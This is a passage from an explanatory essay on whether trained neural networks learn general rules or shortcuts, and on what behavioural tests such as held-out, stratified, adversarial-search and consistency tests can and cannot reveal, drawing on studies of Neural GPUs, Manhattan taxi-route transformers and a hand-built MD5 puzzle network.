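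Others argue that training often finds the general rule if it has enough varied data. The best recent evidence is in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026). Li and Webb gave networks three symbols in a pattern such as ABA or ABB, followed by two new symbols, and the networks had to complete the same pattern. In some training sets, each symbol always played the same role, either A or B, so a network could learn each symbol's role instead of comparing the symbols.

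Held-out accuracy was close to perfect either way, so Li and Webb swapped the roles to tell the two solutions apart. Networks that had trained with 100 symbols in fixed roles failed this test, while networks with larger vocabularies passed. This fits the efficiency account, since each extra symbol adds a role to memorise but does not make comparing symbols harder.

Training on a wider variety of patterns also seemed to help. The researchers changed a network's internal signal for the pattern and checked whether its answer changed to match. With 100 symbols in flexible roles, the answer matched 5% of the time for networks trained on two patterns and 95% of the time for those trained on ten. A low figure might only mean that the network stored the pattern differently. Still, when the researchers trained networks on two patterns for much longer, the figure eventually rose sharply, as in grokking.

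Regularisation (methods such as weight decay that discourage complicated solutions) has a less consistent effect. In the bracket experiment, weight decay made the networks more alike but did not always favour the intended rule. It pushed two-layer networks towards nesting, and one- and three-layer networks towards counting. It also eliminated the rule about the first bracket, which appeared in 18 of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay and in none of the others.

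Researchers disagree about how much the model's design matters. Li and Webb got similar results from transformers and from simpler networks without attention, and concluded that varied data mattered more than design. But in the bracket experiment, no one-layer network learned nesting, while the recurrent networks all tended towards it. The two results are compatible if better data helps only when the design can learn the general rule.

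Models therefore seem most likely to learn general rules when the training examples are varied, many of them contradict the shortcut, and training continues long enough. They are more likely to learn shortcuts that are easy to extract and almost always right in training. Longer training and stronger weight decay are unlikely to help when the shortcut gives the best possible score on the available data, as it did for the pneumonia patients who had asthma.

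## What behavioural tests catch and miss

Most people who use a model will never examine what it has learned, so they have to rely on tests of its answers. What a perfect score guarantees depends on how many inputs the tester tried and how they chose them.

### What a perfect score guarantees

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of all inputs, and a tester draws *n* inputs at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If that chance is below 5%, a perfect score would be surprising, so the tester can rule out that value of *p* with 95% confidence. The highest failure rate that a perfect score leaves open is therefore

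*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a model passes all *n* tests, its failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, which is 0.3% for 1,000 tests. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) recommends the exact formula for small drug trials, where this approximation is less accurate. For 20 passes, the exact limit is 13.9%, while 3/*n* gives 15%.

Rare faults take far more tests to find than common ones. If a model fails on one input in a million, 100,000 random tests have only about a 9.5% chance of finding a failure (1 − 0.999999^100,000). Raising that chance to 95% takes about three million tests. Yet a service that handles ten million requests a day would fail this way about ten times a day.

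The limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test, so testing the asthma rule on hospital patients could not show that it works for patients at home. The tester also has to notice failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that before concluding anything from a trial with no reported side effects, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Asking the same about GenProg's tests would have revealed that some test scripts never checked the image a program produced.

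### Choosing other inputs

A held-out test catches a network that has only memorised its training examples, as the grokking networks had at first. But it consists mostly of common cases. If one kind of case makes up one input in 10,000, a held-out test with 10,000 inputs will include it about once. A stratified test can include it a thousand times, which is how Charton's second score revealed divisors that the first had obscured.

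The tester has to know how to group the test cases, though. If Charton had grouped the pairs by the size of the numbers instead of by their greatest common divisor, accuracy would probably have been about the same in every group of large numbers, and the errors would have seemed random.

Testers can also use inputs that differ from the training examples, for instance by being longer. A network can pass this harder test without having learned a general procedure, as the Neural GPU shows.

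### The network that could not multiply 2 by 2

Kaiser and Sutskever's *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015) introduced the Neural GPU, a network that applies the same local operations once for each symbol in the input, so longer inputs get more steps. One of these networks learned to multiply binary numbers and still worked on numbers with 2,000 digits, but Kaiser and Sutskever could not train one to do long multiplication in decimal.

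Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, taught Neural GPUs to multiply decimal numbers by using larger networks and training them in base 2, then base 4, then base 10. They counted an answer as wrong if any digit was wrong. Testing on longer inputs revealed many failures that did not show up in training error. In one set of experiments, with 15 seeds on each of 13 tasks, 99% of runs had under 1% error on the training data, but only 53% did on much longer inputs.

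The best networks for decimal multiplication passed this test as well, with less than 1% error on random pairs of 100-digit numbers. Price and colleagues then tried very regular inputs. A network could multiply 2 by 2, but with 99 zeros in front of each 2, it wrote a run of stray digits in the middle of the answer. One network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits written this way, though it got 3 times 5 right. It also did much worse when the answer was a hundred 9s or a 1 followed by a hundred zeros.

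Random tests would almost certainly have missed the problem with the zeros. The chance that a random string of 100 digits starts with 99 zeros is 1 in 10^99, and the test needs two such strings.

Networks trained to add had a similar weakness. They added more than 99% of long random numbers correctly but failed when a carry had to travel a long way. In binary, the networks typically failed when a carry travelled more than 20 places. Price and colleagues put the probability of a carry travelling *k* places at 2^−*k*, which is about one in a million for 20 places. In decimal, most networks became unreliable after about six digits. When two random 100-digit numbers are added, a carry passes through seven columns that each add up to 9 in about one in 240,000 sums, so a test of 10,000 random sums has about a 96% chance of containing no such carry.

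Adding long carries to the training examples, which used 20-digit numbers, taught the networks to carry across 20 digits but usually not across 30.

Price and colleagues also trained a network for decimal addition from 1,121 different seeds and measured how many digits a carry had to cross before the network got more than half of such sums wrong. This length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the networks and at least 33 for 5.5%, with the best network reaching 112. They roughly extrapolated that finding a network that could carry across 1,000 digits this way would take 200 million training runs.

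All of this was discovered without reading the weights. Price and colleagues knew how addition works, so they knew which sums were hard. But the tests did not show what procedure the networks had learned. Averaging several networks would remove the errors on pairs with added zeros, because different seeds failed on different pairs, but it would not help with long carries, where all of them failed. A later paper, *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017), got better results with a simpler design, but it remained unclear why some of the networks worked on longer inputs and others did not.

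### Searching for failures

A program can also search for inputs on which a model fails. Weiss and colleagues' program found that a network for checking email addresses accepted 25.net. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested how well such searches measure very rare behaviour. They gave small language models various kinds of random text and chose output tokens that a model produced on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. To find the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs for each kind of text. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for random testing to be useful.

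The search methods changed the input to make the chosen token more likely, then corrected for producing such inputs more often than random sampling would. Another method, which did not need to find any input that produced the token, recorded the model's internal activity just before the output, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. The method assumed that the two parts vary independently, and it turned 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat random sampling, and searching generally worked better.

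*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that searching often finds no examples of the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero, while recombining activity tends to give estimates that are too high. The paper presents a method that approaches a rare event in stages, much as a one-in-a-billion event can be broken into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. This method often did better than recombining when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombining could do better because it tended to overestimate.

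These methods also need an exact description of the failure. It is easy to write a program that checks whether a model has produced a particular token or got a sum right, but much harder to write one that recognises every bad medical recommendation.

### A network that almost always outputs 0

Jane Street, a trading firm, published a puzzle that neither random testing nor ordinary search can solve. Its designers built a neural network by hand, released all the weights, and asked people to work out what it did. The network outputs 0 for almost any text.

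One network calculates a 16-byte code from a text, using a standard procedure called MD5, and outputs 1 only if the code matches one stored in the network. A random text has about one chance in 3 × 10^38 of matching. After a billion random tests, a tester could correctly conclude that fewer than about three inputs in a billion give anything but 0, and still not know what the network was for.

A university student named Alex solved the puzzle by reading. The weights were all whole numbers, so somebody had evidently designed them. The last two layers compared 16 bytes with fixed values. For each byte *v* and its stored value *x*, they calculated

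ReLU(*v* − *x* − 1) − 2 ReLU(*v* − *x*) + ReLU(*v* − *x* + 1)

For whole numbers, this is 1 if *v* equals *x* and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 only if all 16 bytes match.

Alex then tried to work backwards to an input. He simplified the network from about two million units to 75,000 and gave it to programs that solve systems of constraints, but they could not finish. He eventually noticed that a pattern in the layer sizes repeated 32 times, and guessed that the network was computing a standard hash function. He compared several with the activity in the second-to-last layer and found that MD5 matched.

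Even this reading did not give him the answer, because MD5 is designed to be hard to reverse. He had to guess texts until one produced the right code. The solution was two English words separated by a space, and his first list of 10,000 common words was too short to include both.

Reading the network also uncovered a bug that its designers didn't know about. For texts longer than 32 characters, the network stored the length incorrectly and calculated the wrong code. It still output 0, so a test of its answers would almost certainly have missed the bug.

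People designed this case to be extreme. It proves that a network can have a purpose that almost no test of its outputs would reveal, but it is not evidence that training produces such networks.

### Are a model's answers consistent?

A test can also compare a model's answers with one another. Vafa, Chen and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), using transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route was a starting point, a destination and a list of directions, such as north or south-west. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes through a map with altered distances, and a third on random walks.

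In the usual tests, almost every next turn the models predicted was legal, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid. But legal moves can be weak evidence that a model tracks its location. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions without keeping track of the board.

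They therefore looked at longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, exactly the same turns are legal from there on. The researchers took pairs of such routes and checked whether each model accepted the same continuations after both. They counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. Because this test uses the model's probabilities as well as its most probable answer, it can detect an inconsistency before it causes a visible mistake. All three models did badly, and the two trained on shortest routes were also poor at distinguishing different places.

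Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the street map implied by each model's routes. The maps contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. As a check, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the random-walk model's error rate, and this map was much closer to the real one.

The shortest-route model produced valid routes 99% of the time. When 1% of its turns were replaced with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, that share fell to 66%. When 10% were replaced, it fell to 6%.

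### The map was there

Vafa and colleagues concluded from these results that the models were very far from recovering the real street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, have since found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. They could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy from the model's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different intersection next to the destination, the model usually chose the correct turn from that intersection.

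The table compares the three models. The middle columns come from Vafa and colleagues, and the last from Beckmann and colleagues.

| Training routes | Consistency score for routes to the same place (1 is perfect) | Valid routes with the least likely turn forced 75% of the time | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with altered distances | 0.05 | 0% | 17.1% |
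| Random walks | 0.50 | 51% | 99.6% |

The random-walk model makes mistakes because it loses track of its position on the map. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity, so when the signal for the current intersection is weak, the signal for another can override it. The signal is weakest after at least 60 turns, when the destination is still at least 20 turns away. Only 0.1% of positions in ordinary routes meet both conditions, compared with 5.4% in the routes used to draw the map.

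The consistency test was also affected. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes. The model had correctly located the shared intersection in all of them, including 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures arose later, when the continuations led the model into unfamiliar situations.

When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every turn, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their explanation, but many of the detour failures remain unexplained.

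The tests correctly showed that the model was unreliable, but the conclusion about its map was wrong. To become more reliable, the model probably needs practice on long, wandering routes, whereas a model without a map would need to learn the streets. The original conclusion holds up better for the other two models. Even there, Vafa and colleagues could work out the current intersection from the models' activity in more than 90% of examples. Unlike that measure, the newer one counts rarely visited intersections as much as busy ones, so the low figures do not prove that these models have no map.

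### Orbits and forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then gave it a new task, training it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the model had organised its predictions around Newton's laws.

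The model predicted forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they got a different meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. They found the correct law every time when they used a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of this on how the transformer received its data. Each coordinate was given as one of 7,000 bins, each a separate symbol, so the transformer had to learn which bins were next to each other, and did so only roughly. They trained new models on simpler orbits with ordinary numbers as coordinates. A model that could use the last 100 positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, and one that could use only the last two represented the force almost perfectly.

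The model with the longer context also predicted orbits more accurately. Fitting an ellipse is a good way to continue an orbit of this kind, so it is an unfamiliar but sound solution for that task. It is a shortcut only if people expect the model to handle other problems in mechanics. Liu and colleagues showed that the information was present in the models' activity but did not change that activity to test whether the models used it.

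### Internal checks compared with accuracy

In *Beyond Accuracy* (March 2026), Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr compared ordinary scores with checks of a model's internal activity. Their models had to turn English requests into database queries. A request might ask for a "url" when the database calls that column "website", so a model needs the description of the database to be sure of the right name. The researchers trained one small language model with these descriptions and another without them.

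On the names in the queries, the model trained without descriptions scored 93.5% and the other 99.1%, which the researchers round down to a gap of 5 percentage points. They then tested both models on 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the description. To pass, a model had to meet three conditions:

- changing the word changed the model's preference between two answers by a minimum amount
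- restoring the original activity for that word at a single layer reversed at least 90% of the change
- that layer was among those that worked for most other prompts

The model trained with descriptions passed on 76% of pairs, and the other passed on 59%. Habibi and colleagues take this 17-point gap as evidence that internal checks distinguish the two models better.

The evidence is weak. It comes from only two models, and with 100 pairs, sampling error alone means the gap between them on the internal checks could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. The paper also reports a stricter behavioural score, the share of queries answered exactly right, on which the models scored 72.1% and 94.0%. This 22-point gap is larger than the one measured by the internal checks. The paper gives the size of the main effect as 1.23 in the text but 0.93 in a table.

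A simple behavioural test separates the models even better. When the researchers withheld the descriptions from the model trained with them, its share of exactly correct queries fell from 94.0% to 0%, so it clearly depended on them. The other model had never seen a description in training, yet it passed the internal checks more than half the time. Such checks may prove useful, but this experiment mostly shows the value of choosing a better behavioural test.

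### Could a test have found the same faults?

The table lists a fault that each kind of test has exposed and one that it can miss.

| Kind of test | Fault it exposed | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out | Networks that had only memorised | Long carries in addition |
| Stratified | Charton's base-10 network never answers with a multiple of 3 | Faults that cut across the chosen groups |
| Longer or shifted inputs | Neural GPUs that worked only on short numbers | Wrong products after a row of zeros |
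| Structured inputs | Those wrong products | Claude's miscount after @@ |
| Search for counterexamples | An email checker that accepts 25.net | The two words in Jane Street's puzzle |
| Probabilities as well as answers | Taxi models that are inconsistent about one place | Why they are inconsistent |

In principle, a test can expose any shortcut, because a shortcut gives wrong answers on some inputs that people care about. Many of the shortcuts researchers found by reading models would have been easy to find by testing. Anyone who has learned to carry might try 44,445 + 55,555 on an addition network, and anyone testing a model on nested lists might try a longer list. Such tests take minutes, while Gao and colleagues spent about a day reading each circuit. Tests also work on models that nobody knows how to read.

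But a tester has to think of the right input. There are only about 9,000 two-character strings of ordinary keyboard symbols, so a computer could easily have tried them all in the middle of Claude's lines of text. Nobody had a reason to do this until Gurnee and colleagues had read how Claude counts characters. Testing the diabetes model on nail fungus was also easy, but nobody had a reason to do that either until someone had read the model.

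Reading what a model has learned is even more valuable when the records used to test it are misleading. The records were misleading in the case of the asthma rule, so more tests against them would only have confirmed it.

A reading of what a model has learned can be wrong or incomplete, so it also needs tests. Gao and colleagues tested the failures that their bracket circuit implied, but He and colleagues did not test the error predicted for their graph network, so that error is less certain.

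### When every input can be tried

If a tester can try every input and knows the right answers, testing alone shows whether the model is correct. Trying every pair did this for the networks that combine shuffles, while the compact proofs worked for only about half of them. Reading such a network can still show how it works or help predict what similar networks will do on larger problems.

However, testing every possible input soon becomes impossible. A computer checking a million pairs a second could test all ten billion pairs of numbers with up to five digits in under three hours. For numbers with up to ten digits, it would need about three million years.

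Reading a network can sometimes reduce the number of inputs that need testing. Alex could not try every text on Jane Street's network, but he had traced its bug to how it stored the text's length. There were only 55 possible lengths, so he tried them all.
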